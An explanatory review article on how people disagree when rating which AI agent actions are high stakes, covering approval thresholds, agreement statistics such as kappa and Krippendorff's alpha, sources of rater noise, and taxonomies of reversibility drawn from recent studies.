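# Human Disagreement About Which AI Agent Actions Are High Stakes

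## What is being rated, and how is agreement measured?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting in other programs. It can respond to a request by opening a mailbox or paying an invoice, whereas a chatbot responds with text. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". This description doesn't specify when a person should step in.

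If a person has to approve every action an AI agent takes, the work is slow, and people who review many requests in a row give each one less thought. Letting the agent act without approval is faster, but it might make a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. Many designs therefore let routine actions through and hold high-stakes ones for review. An action is high stakes if someone judges its possible harm large enough to need a check first, and people judge the same action differently. Researchers have only recently begun to study these differences for agent actions, and they take most of their methods from medicine, law and psychology, where people have rated severity for much longer.

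An agent action is a step in which the system reads or changes something outside itself, but it isn't obvious how large a step to count as one action. For phone apps, *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole sequence of taps and swipes as one action if it leads to a final execution, such as pressing a submit button. For agents that work through software tools, the natural unit is the tool call, which consists of the name of an operation and its details. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents should check with their users, and a typical call in it removes the file preview.png from a Downloads folder in "trash" mode. With a different word in place of "trash", the same call would delete the file permanently. Anyone who rates the tool without these details is rating what it could do, and may be far off about a particular use.

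### From a proposed action to a decision

Impact-based oversight uses the rated impact of an action to determine whether it runs, goes to a person or stops. For example, a bookkeeping agent that is about to pay an invoice writes the payment as a tool call, with payee and amount, and a layer of software holds the call before it reaches the bank. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a layer for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The layer intercepts each call, then forwards it, prompts the user or blocks it.

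Next, a person or a program rates the held call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a scorer with five inputs: the kind of operation, the resource it touches, signs that untrusted text has influenced the agent, the chain of delegated permissions behind the request, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. Paying the invoice would rate as risky on several of these, because money leaves a financial account and the instruction to send it came from a document that an outsider wrote.

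Software then compares the rating with the approval threshold, the lowest rating at which an action stops for a check. With a threshold of 6, a payment rated 5 goes through without review, while the same payment rated 6 waits for a person. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for company systems in which the waiting action continues if it is approved and is terminated if it is rejected. If nobody answers in time, the system either terminates the action or keeps holding it, depending on how the organisation has configured it, so an unread request leaves the invoice unpaid.

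*Authorization Architectures* keeps fixed prohibitions separate from the risk score, which only sorts the actions that policy permits. For example, a policy may forbid sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, however low the estimated risk. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of what the agent has done, which is less demanding than approval and covers more actions. They add that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand.

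A system can also do without a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives an escalation rule with three tests joined by "or":

escalate if p(success) < τ, or the action is on the irreversible list, or its cost exceeds the spending limit

Here τ is the lowest confidence at which the agent may proceed alone. Someone has already done the rating by writing the list of irreversible actions and setting the spending limit, so no one scores the invoice at payment. In either design, people use judgement to rate the action and set the cut-off, and the comparison between them is mechanical.

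### Five judgements behind one word

A colleague who judges whether it is "high stakes" for an agent to delete a folder may be answering any of five questions.

One is severity, meaning how bad the consequences would be if the deletion turned out to be unwanted or mistaken. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, varies several parts of severity, namely how harmful the action's direct effect is, how many people or things it touches, how defenceless they are, and how much else depends on the component. Leaked credentials are worse than a scheduling error, and a mistake in a company-wide email template is worse than the same mistake in a personal draft. Two raters can both answer "7" while thinking of different parts of severity.

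Reversibility is a separate judgement about how fully the effects can be undone, by whom, and with how much effort or money. Pochampally gives the example of a generated thumbnail in a Downloads folder. Because the thumbnail is worthless, moving it to a bin that keeps files for 30 days and erasing it permanently are about equally unimportant, but only the move can be undone. The experts whom Zhang and colleagues consulted began with three classes of reversibility and concluded that three were too few. Some scales combine the two judgements. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades a hijacked agent's actions on a scale from L0 to L6, where irreversible actions rank above reversible ones, actions that reach beyond their proper scope rank above both, and actions that expand access rights rank above all of these. A consistent scale makes raters' work easier, but this one ranks permanently deleting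 a worthless file above a reversible change to an important one, which is not how most people would use the word "severe".

Severity is how bad the harm would be if something went wrong, so the likelihood of harm needs a separate estimate. For example, someone rating expected loss would give the same score to a $10,000 transfer with a one per cent chance of going to the wrong account and a $100 purchase that is certain to be a waste, while someone rating severity would score the transfer a hundred times higher. The textbook rule above considers likelihood in its confidence test but not in its list of irreversible actions, whereas a general "risk score" usually combines likelihood and severity.

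Whether the task authorised an action depends on the user's instruction, and may not be clear from the action itself. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent proposes to move a meeting. In one version, the user has told it to move Project Sync to 3 PM; in the other, the user has only asked for a review of tomorrow's calendar conflicts. The edit and any damage it could do are the same in both versions, but in the second the edit is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave. *AgentDoG2* (2026) uses a model to review each step before it runs. The reviewer's instructions include this distinction, stating that a sensitive tool does not by itself make an action unsafe and that an authorised action can be safe in a risky context.

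The last question is whether the person wants to be asked. Yan treats this as a separate standard that can conflict with authorisation. Someone who asks an agent to book a ride to the airport has plainly authorised it to spend money on the ride, but may still want to see the price first. Wanting to be asked for permission also differs from having information the agent needs. Pochampally separates "May I permanently delete this file?" from "Which of the two files with this name do you mean?" because the agent would need to ask the second question even if it had full permission.

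Existing instruments mix these judgements. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether a supervising model lets an agent continue. It instructs the model to involve a human only when an action is materially risky, then defines risky with a list that includes "costly", "low-confidence", "protected" and "low-reversibility". Zhang and colleagues set their levels of impact by how much user intervention an action calls for, from comfortable automation to direct user control, so their "impact" ratings partly measure the wish to be asked. The judgements are hard to separate even when researchers try. Pochampally wrote matched pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, but a later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

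Two people may hold the same beliefs about an action and still rate its stakes 3 and 8 because they interpreted the question differently. Any measure of disagreement about "stakes" includes some disagreement of this kind, and the amount depends on how the question is worded.

### Who gives the rating

Most published figures come from annotators, people whom researchers recruit to label written descriptions. Pochampally used three computer-science students. Yan's three annotators judged tools from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs, without running them. Annotators have time, a codebook and no stake in the outcome. A user who gets an approval request mid-task owns the files involved and knows what they intended, but may have only seconds to decide.

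Shavit and colleagues distinguish the user from the model developer, who trains the underlying model, and the system deployer, who builds and runs the agent on top of it and often knows the field of use better than the other two. All three can restrict what an agent does. The paper leaves open how a user or deployer should determine which actions need approval. Banks and similar firms may leave this decision to senior staff. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the head of the business line gives the agent an impact score from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer countersigns it. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one whose recommendations a human decision-maker uses scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The score covers the whole agent and is set before the agent has done anything.

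Agents' actions also affect people who don't rate them. Zhang and colleagues added a category for effects on other users after workshop participants pointed out that a recipient cannot "unsee" a message sent in error. None of the approval procedures above lets the recipient give an opinion.

Models now do much of the rating. Shang and colleagues had three model judges vote on each response and checked the votes against human labels. Some commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, have a mode in which a model handles approvals. A model can rate every call, and do it faster than any person could. But its ratings still need to be compared with a standard, usually a set of human ratings, so it still matters how well the humans agree.

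### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It works poorly when one label is much more common than the other, which is normal for agents because most of their actions are harmless.

In an invented example, Mia and Tom each label the same 100 actions.

| | Tom: high stakes | Tom: harmless | Total |
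|---|---|---|---|
| **Mia: high stakes** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mia: harmless** | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Mia and Tom agree on 95 of 100 actions, but they agree on only one of the six that at least one of them called high stakes. If Mia handles the approvals, three actions run that Tom would have stopped.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. As *Beyond kappa* sets it out, it needs two quantities. Observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of matching labels, here 0.95. Expected agreement, pₑ, is the share that would match if each rater kept to their own overall rates but the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other. The formula is

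κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Mia says "high stakes" 3% of the time and Tom 4%, so by chance they would both say it on 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 of the actions and both say "harmless" on 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312. That makes pₑ = 0.9324 and κ = 0.0176 / 0.0676, or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 95 matches had split almost evenly, with 47 joint "high stakes" labels and 48 joint "harmless" ones, kappa would have been 0.90.

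Kappa can also fall well below raw agreement in published data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 of them rated "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Splitting the same 53 matches more evenly between "yes" and "no" raised kappa to 0.77. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software failures, reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions about one set of annotations, but kappa was 0.59.

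Kappa can understate agreement, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than percent agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarizes the objection that Cohen's correction treats raters as if they were always guessing. If Mia and Tom both say "harmless" because they can see that the actions are harmless, the formula still counts most of that shared competence as luck. For rare high-stakes actions, it is sensible to publish the whole table, or at least the agreement on the rare label, alongside the coefficient.

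Plain kappa also treats every mismatch alike, which suits labels but not scales. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. In *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in chatbots, trained raters gave exactly the same severity score on a four-point scale only 53–55% of the time, but on the two scales used, their scores were within one point of each other in 91.9% and 95.3% of cases. One-point disagreements matter less when scores are averaged than when they are used for oversight. An approval threshold has to fall between two neighbouring points, so a one-point disagreement across it determines whether an action runs or is stopped.

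Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against percent agreement altogether and sort the alternatives by study design. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa takes more, provided everyone has seen every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works when raters have each seen only part of the set. Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

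Dₒ is the average disagreement among raters of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were paired at random across all items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1; for a 0 to 10 scale, researchers usually square the difference. Pochampally's three annotators reached an alpha of .543 on whether the agent should act or do anything else, meaning their disagreement was a little under half of what random pairing would produce. When all four possible responses were treated as separate categories, the same labels gave an alpha of .437. Alphas from studies with different numbers of categories are therefore hard to compare.

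For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest coming from the raters. There are two common versions: the consistency version ignores whether one rater scores everything higher than another, while the absolute-agreement version treats that as disagreement. Some studies report "the ICC" without saying which version they used. The difference matters a good deal when a threshold is applied to the ratings, because a rater who scores everything higher can put more items above it.

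High agreement on any of these measures does not prove that the ratings are meaningful. Kraus and Kroll recount how a group at UCLA classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get its coders to agree. It succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An agreement coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not what form the disagreement takes. *Noise* (2021), a book about professional judgement by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, provides terms for describing that form. It defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should be identical, and bias as the average error. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman and Nesterak discuss an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters to differ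 by about 10 per cent when pricing the same case, when the actual figure was nearer 55 per cent.

The book divides this variability into parts, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate for cancer doctors:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some raters are stricter than others across all items. Pattern noise arises because raters order or weigh particular items differently. Occasion noise, a component of pattern noise, is variation in one person's ratings of the same item at different times.

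An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Ana, Ben and Carla rate four agent actions from 0 to 10, and the system stops any action rated 6 or above. The last column shows an alternative set of ratings for Carla, with the same four scores in a different order.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Carla | Carla, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Move a team meeting | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
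| Email a price quote to a customer | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Delete an old project folder | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| **Average** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **Actions stopped at 6** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first three columns, no two people give any action the same score, so exact agreement is zero. But all three put the actions in the same order with the same gaps, so the consistency version of the intraclass correlation is 1. The absolute-agreement version is 0.87. All the disagreement is level noise, measured as the standard deviation of the three people's averages, which is about 0.8 of a point. Pattern noise is zero. This small difference in level changes which actions the threshold stops. Under Ana's ratings it stops only the deletion, but under Ben's or Carla's it also stops the price quote. If Ana's threshold were lowered to 5, the same two actions would be stopped under all three people's ratings.

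In the reordered case, Carla thinks moving the meeting is serious because two people have booked flights around it, and she is relaxed about the folder because she knows there is a backup. Her average is still 5, so level noise does not change, but pattern noise rises from zero to about 1.3 points and system noise rises to about 1.6. Both versions of the intraclass correlation fall to roughly 0.46. Counting stopped actions would not reveal this disagreement. Carla and Ben each stop two actions, but the price quote is the only one they both stop, and Carla and Ana have no stopped action in common. Changing Carla's threshold cannot make her decisions match theirs, because any threshold that stops the deletion also stops the meeting and the quote.

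Strict and lenient raters are easy to find in real labelling work. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced colleagues marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's chance-corrected agreement with them was close to zero. Pattern noise is harder to spot and may be larger. National Academies slides on noise, which use criminal sentencing as their example, describe it as the largest of the three types of noise.

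Occasion noise cannot be detected unless someone rates the same item twice. Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast on which Sunstein discussed the book, cited a study of 1.5 million court decisions in which judges were harsher after the local football team had lost. Few people who label agent actions are shown the same action again a week later. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a related study, repeated five questions to measure each annotator's consistency. Without repeats, a rater who has changed their mind can't be distinguished from one who holds a settled and unusual view.

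Published noise figures are also hard to interpret without knowing the formula used. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute level noise as above, but they first define pattern noise as the spread of the average labels across items. Under that definition, a set of 60 plausible and 40 implausible statements has a pattern noise of 0.49 even if the annotators agree on every statement. They noticed the problem and proposed a second formula, which gives zero under perfect agreement but also gives zero when annotators disagree by the same amount on every item.

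The word "noise" is open to dispute. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong, which is fair for a diagnosis. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) reply in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* that the stable part of pattern noise is what their own field calls a judgement policy, the product of a person's goals, values, training and experience. They add that differences between policies "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion". In the case of Carla's backup, for example, she may simply know more than Ana does. Kahneman's definition allows for such differences, since he applied it mainly to organisations that want their judgements to be consistent. A company that runs one purchasing agent for all its staff is probably such an organisation, but a thousand households, each with its own assistant, are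 not.

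## How far do trained raters agree on what an action does and whether it can be undone?

A study of phone apps by Zhang and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington gives the most detailed figures on how far trained annotators agree about agent actions. Annotators rated each action's impact and answered a series of other questions about it, so the results show where they disagreed. Two annotators gave the same answer about how easily someone could undo an action only 55.5% of the time.

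### Ten categories of effect

Zhang and colleagues drafted a list of the ways a phone action can matter, then revised it in four one-hour workshops with a total of 12 experts in language models, AI safety and phone interfaces. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and considered which actions they would want to confirm. One expert recalled accidentally changing the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She didn't notice straight away, and the change had a lasting effect on how she learned. The finished taxonomy has ten categories, with 35 possible answers in total. One category covers how long an effect lasts.

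Existing collections of phone recordings mostly show people browsing and searching, so the team asked 15 participants to make new ones. The participants operated a remote phone through a web page, mostly with test accounts, and recorded actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. Of their 250 recordings, 209 showed a complete action. The team also sampled two existing collections, which added 744 usable recordings from AndroidControl and 484 from MoTIF.

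For each recording, two of sixteen trained annotators answered the questions, and a third settled any disagreement. The table shows how often the first two agreed before the third stepped in.

| Category | What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| User intent* | What the user was trying to do | 51.6% |
| Impact on the interface* | What changed on the screen | 62.3% |
| Impact on the user* | Effects on knowledge, assets, habits or privacy | 69.4% |
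| Impact on other users* | Effects on what others receive, their privacy or their view of the user | 77.9% |
| Reversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 55.5% |
| Roll-back effects | What remains after someone undoes it | 90.5% |
| Idempotency | Whether repeating the action does anything more | 95.8% |
| Statefulness | Whether the effect depends on circumstances | 98.1% |
| Overall impact | Minimal, moderate or significant | 95.0% |

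*Annotators could choose several answers.

Annotators could choose several answers to some questions, which gave them more ways to differ and may explain some of the low figures near the top. Multiple answers can't explain the figure for reversibility, where annotators chose one of five options: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, reversible in several steps within a time limit, reversible to a degree that depends on the stage of the process, or irreversible without outside help.

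These answers overlap. A shopper can cancel an online order with one tap before it ships, but has to return the goods after that. This is the taxonomy's example of an action whose reversibility depends on the stage, but an annotator could also say that the shopper has a time limit. Account deletion appears in two definitions: it is reversible in several steps if the owner can restore the account by confirming their identity, and irreversible without outside help if customer service has to restore it. An annotator who sees a "delete account" button may have no way of knowing which applies.

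Even a single rater can reach two answers about whether an action can be undone. Zhang and colleagues wrote a worked example, for use in instructions to language models, about taking a screenshot of a credit card number. They label the screenshot instantly reversible, with deletion returning the phone to its initial state. In the explanation below the labels, they add that deleting the picture doesn't undo the exposure of the number. Both statements are reasonable, since the label concerns the file and not whether the number stays secret.

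### What 95% agreement on impact means

The annotators often disagreed about what the actions did, but surprisingly, they agreed almost perfectly on how much impact the actions had. The mix of actions may be the reason, since people agree easily when nearly everything is harmless, as with Mia and Tom's 100 actions.

In the team's own recordings, the final ratings were 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. With this mix, two raters would agree by chance about 37% of the time, so 95% agreement would give an excellent kappa of about 0.92. In MoTIF, by contrast, only 1.86% of actions had at least moderate impact. If the 95% described MoTIF alone, kappa would be about −0.37.

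That last number shows the direction of the problem but can't be the true value. Two people who each use the higher ratings for 1.86% of actions can disagree on at most 3.7% of actions, but 95% agreement means the first two annotators disagreed on 5%. They must have used the higher ratings more often than those ratings appear in the final labels. Kappa would then be between about zero and 0.4, depending on how the third annotator settled the disputes.

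Zhang and colleagues don't say which recordings the 95% covers. If it covers all 1,437, about 15% of the actions had at least moderate impact, and kappa for the simpler question of whether an action reached that level would be about 0.8. But agreement could still be much weaker on the actions that matter. The other 5% is 72 recordings. If all 72 were among the team's own 209, which participants had made because the actions seemed worth worrying about, the annotators agreed on only 66% of those 209, and kappa for them would be about 0.45.

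These calculations are rough because they use the final proportions instead of each annotator's own. They still show that the same published percentage can occur with either excellent or poor agreement.

The disputes may have been concentrated among the more serious actions. Zhang and colleagues report that some annotators gave the same answers in the detailed categories but disagreed on whether the impact was moderate or significant, and attribute this to differences in what people feel is impactful. The levels depend on how involved the rater wants to be, so two people can agree that a purchase spends money and takes several steps to reverse, but disagree about whether they would approve it (moderate) or insist on making it themselves (significant).

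### Agreement on what a tool can do

Yan obtained much better agreement by asking a narrower question. Three annotators labelled 120 software tools, which Yan selected from a collection of 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. For each tool, they recorded the types of action it could take, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending, and whether it handled sensitive data, such as health or financial records. They also recorded whether its effects stayed within the user's environment or reached other people, money or the physical world.

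Krippendorff's alpha was .88 for the type of action, and Fleiss' kappa was .89 for sensitive data and for outside effects. Both coefficients correct for chance, so a large number of obviously harmless tools can't explain these results, though it might explain the 95% in the phone study.

The labels describe what a tool could do, not a particular use of it, so the annotators didn't have to judge how bad a deletion would be or whether anyone could reverse it. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but perhaps not all of it, because they also used different material and different people.

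Yan also tested whether a language model could apply the labels. On 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model's main label matched the human consensus 90.0% of the time, but its complete set of action labels matched only 69.0% of the time. Yan then simulated a rule that forbade one type of action, and the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it changed its action labels for five of them. It gave ten clear tools the same labels every time. Agreement on capability is high on average but weaker for tools whose descriptions are ambiguous.

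People also agree well on whether an action belongs to the task. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labeled 2,264 actions by computer-use agents as either aligned with the task or one of three kinds of misalignment, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. An experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. Annotators can compare an action with the text of the user's task, but they have no such text to consult when judging how much harm would be too much.

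### Safety verdicts and severity ratings

Several recent datasets report how much people agree on whether an agent behaved safely. Shang and colleagues had human annotators judge 84 cases, including some on which their model judges had disagreed. The annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with an alpha of .759. In four scenarios, the user's request was so ambiguous that the annotators couldn't settle on a defensible label, so the team removed them from the benchmark. Removing them is sensible when building a test, but a deployed agent will still receive ambiguous requests, so agreement on a cleaned dataset probably overstates agreement in use.

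In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals from the internet industry labelled 198 outputs of phone-use agents as safe, unsafe or a failure of capability, with a written safety protocol for reference. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 to 0.85 over the whole sample. For the 40 borderline cases it was 0.57 to 0.91, which is too wide to show whether they found these harder.

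Other high agreement figures are weak evidence of reliable judgment because nearly every item passed. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) built matched sets of tasks in which some actions look risky but are permitted and others look routine but are forbidden. Human reviewers checked, among other things, that each set had the intended contrast, and independent labels on a repeated subset agreed 92.2% to 99.5% of the time. However, the tasks passed these checks in 97.0% to 99.7% of cases, and two reviewers who marked "pass" at random at those rates would agree about 94% to 99% of the time. The results suggest that the team constructed its tasks well, but they don't show that people can reliably separate the few bad items from the rest.

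Independent human ratings of severity are much harder to find than verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". The largest relevant collection is *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Each website had one trained annotator, who spent up to an hour looking for actions that would change something and rated each one SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Three reviewers then checked the ratings against the definitions. The reviewers could see the ratings they were checking, so this step makes the labels more consistent but doesn't measure how far people would have agreed on their own.

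Annotators in *WebGuard* who were unsure about an action's risk could carry it out and revise their rating after seeing the result. Someone who approves an agent's action in advance can't do this. The scale also combines severity and reversibility, since an action can be HIGH because its consequences are significant or because they are irreversible. Booking a test drive and deleting an account are both examples of HIGH actions, although most people would find the booking much easier to undo.

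*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses preliminary labels from three language models, on a five-level scale that combines reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. Agreement among those models wouldn't show whether people agree.

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) reports how far human annotators agreed about harm in incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI systems. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.58, 0.74 and 0.82, with the highest figure based on only 11 incidents. The annotators read about events whose outcome was already known, which is easier than predicting an outcome. Their categories were no harm, harm issue, near miss and actual harm event. These don't grade how bad an event was, so two annotators could agree perfectly on the category and still disagree about which events were serious.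 Bahidika treats every harm event as "severe", and acknowledges that the category covers events of very different sizes.

### Five classes of reversibility

The poor agreement on reversibility in the phone study needs more explanation, because reversibility sounds like a matter of fact. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is the most careful attempt to define reversibility for agent actions. It divides actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

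| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
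| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action qualifies for R1 only if it meets three conditions. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. The person or system whose action it is (the "principal" in Waghmare and Sufi's terms) must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of changes may satisfy the first condition but neither of the others.

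Each condition leaves room for disagreement. Suppose an agent deletes a customer record, and the company has a backup that only its IT department can restore. Someone who thinks of the company as the principal could rate the deletion R1, because the company's own IT department can restore the record. Someone who thinks of the employee using the agent would rate it R3, because the employee has to ask for help. Both know how the backup works, but they interpret "you" differently when they ask whether "you" can undo the deletion.

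Actions that outsiders see are similarly hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if someone can later delete the stored message. But if a notification is only a side effect of a change, they rate the change and ignore the notification. Under this rule, moving a meeting counts as easy to reverse even if the calendar emails every guest. A rater who considers that some guests may have rearranged their day would choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary between disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance, and they don't treat every departure from their rule as a rater's mistake.

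### A file restored over a colleague's work

Suppose a system saves a copy of a project plan on a shared drive, and an agent then rewrites the plan's second paragraph. An hour later, a colleague adds a budget to the fifth paragraph. The user then notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong.

A rater who considers only the saved copy would choose R1, since the user can restore it in seconds. But restoring it would also delete the budget. Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with four versions of a small text file, and restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work every time. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit worked in all four cases. A rater who has that method in mind might choose R1, because it removes the mistake completely, or R2, because the result is an acceptable equivalent and not the original file.

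The merge worked because the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the method stopped and left the file unchanged. That case is rated R3 because a person would have to reconcile the two versions. If the colleague had already sent the faulty plan to a client, the mistake would be a disclosure, rated R4.

These ratings differ partly because raters define recovery differently. Restoring the saved copy succeeds if the aim is to return the file to its earlier state, but fails if the aim is to remove the mistake and keep everyone's legitimate work. Raters also differ in what they expect to happen. When the agent asks for approval, the colleague hasn't opened the file and the client hasn't received it, so a rating of reversibility is partly a prediction about how soon someone will notice a mistake and what other people will do before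 then. Someone who works alone on most files and someone who shares everything with a busy team could have good reason to give different ratings.

### Restoration and compensation

Compensating for an action differs from restoring what it changed, because the effect stays in place and something is added to make up for it, such as a refund or an apology. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this distinction to label each action of a computer-using agent as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Clearing a draft from a text field is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation message, although the recipients have already read the original. Completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

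Compensation requires someone to decide that the result is good enough, which is often easy for software. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table and then removed it, the database in some cases kept a small, empty bookkeeping table. Hardly anyone would mind, but the state differs from the original, so they rate the operation R2. After a mistaken message, however, the sender might consider a quick correction enough when the recipient does not. R2 is defined by which leftover effects the principal accepts, so the recipient's opinion doesn't affect the rating.

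The same kind of mistake gets different ratings on different researchers' scales. Yang, Pu and colleagues consider a mistaken notification compensatable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts financial agents' actions into twelve classes and describes notifying a customer or publishing something as "hard to reverse". Waghmare and Sufi would rate the intended delivery of a message to outsiders R4, their highest class. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent tells the user's boss that the user is quitting, in an app that lets senders retract messages for two minutes. They label this reversible in several steps within a time limit and say that reversing it restores the initial state, but they rate its impact significant, partly because of the social consequences.

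None of these teams has made an obvious error. The quitting example is based on the message in the app, while R4 is based on what the recipient may already know. But their choices limit what a high agreement score can show. Annotators who learn one team's definitions may agree closely with one another and still disagree with equally consistent annotators from another team. An organisation that combines labels from several datasets would bring these differences into its own ratings, even if every dataset had a kappa of 0.9.

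### What a test can settle

Some disagreements about reversibility have factual answers. Waghmare and Sufi looked at what happens to unsaved writing when an agent closes a browser tab. In the browser versions they tested, reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three. If the page itself saved each change on the user's computer, the text came back in every browser.

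Two raters may therefore disagree about closing a tab only because they are picturing different browsers or web pages, and a description that includes these details could lead them to agree. Testing an action can also correct a rating that everyone would have accepted. Programmers use a system called Git to track versions of their code, and the draft ratings put saving a set of changes in Git in R1 because a standard command undoes it. Waghmare and Sufi found that if the programmer was in the middle of merging two versions, the undo command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was in progress.

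Tests can't show whether a colleague counts as an outsider or whether an apology makes up for a message. Whoever writes the raters' instructions has to choose a rule in these cases. Raters can then apply it consistently, even if some would have preferred a different one.

### A review of 150 tools

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, including every tool the draft had rated R1 or R2. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower.

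The number of sampled tools rated R1 fell from 31 in the draft to two after the review, while the number rated R4 rose from 34 to 65. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders would observe a change, who could carry out a recovery, and whether a rating should allow for possible failures. A stricter assumption about outsiders applies to many tools at once, so it would push ratings in one direction, as level noise does. It would also change how often an agent stops for approval. By default, the software asks for approval of actions rated R2 or higher. The draft put 65 of the sampled tools below that threshold, and the review reduced that to 31.

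However, these figures, including the 51% match, don't measure how often two people would agree independently. Sufi gave the first nine ratings individually, with explanations, and one of those followed an AI recommendation. For the other 139, an AI system proposed ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because it rated a browser search tool as having no effect when the tool has an option to write its results to a file. The comparison is therefore mostly between two sets of AI-assisted judgements, and Sufi, who approved the second set, also helped to write the definitions. It does identify assumptions that the instructions need to settle.

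Waghmare and Sufi also compared their draft with how developers had marked their own tools. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as interacting with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from the draft. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the agent would have to ask for approval. Some of the mismatch comes from the translation, because no combination of marks corresponds to R2, which covers actions whose damage a refund or a replacement would make up for.

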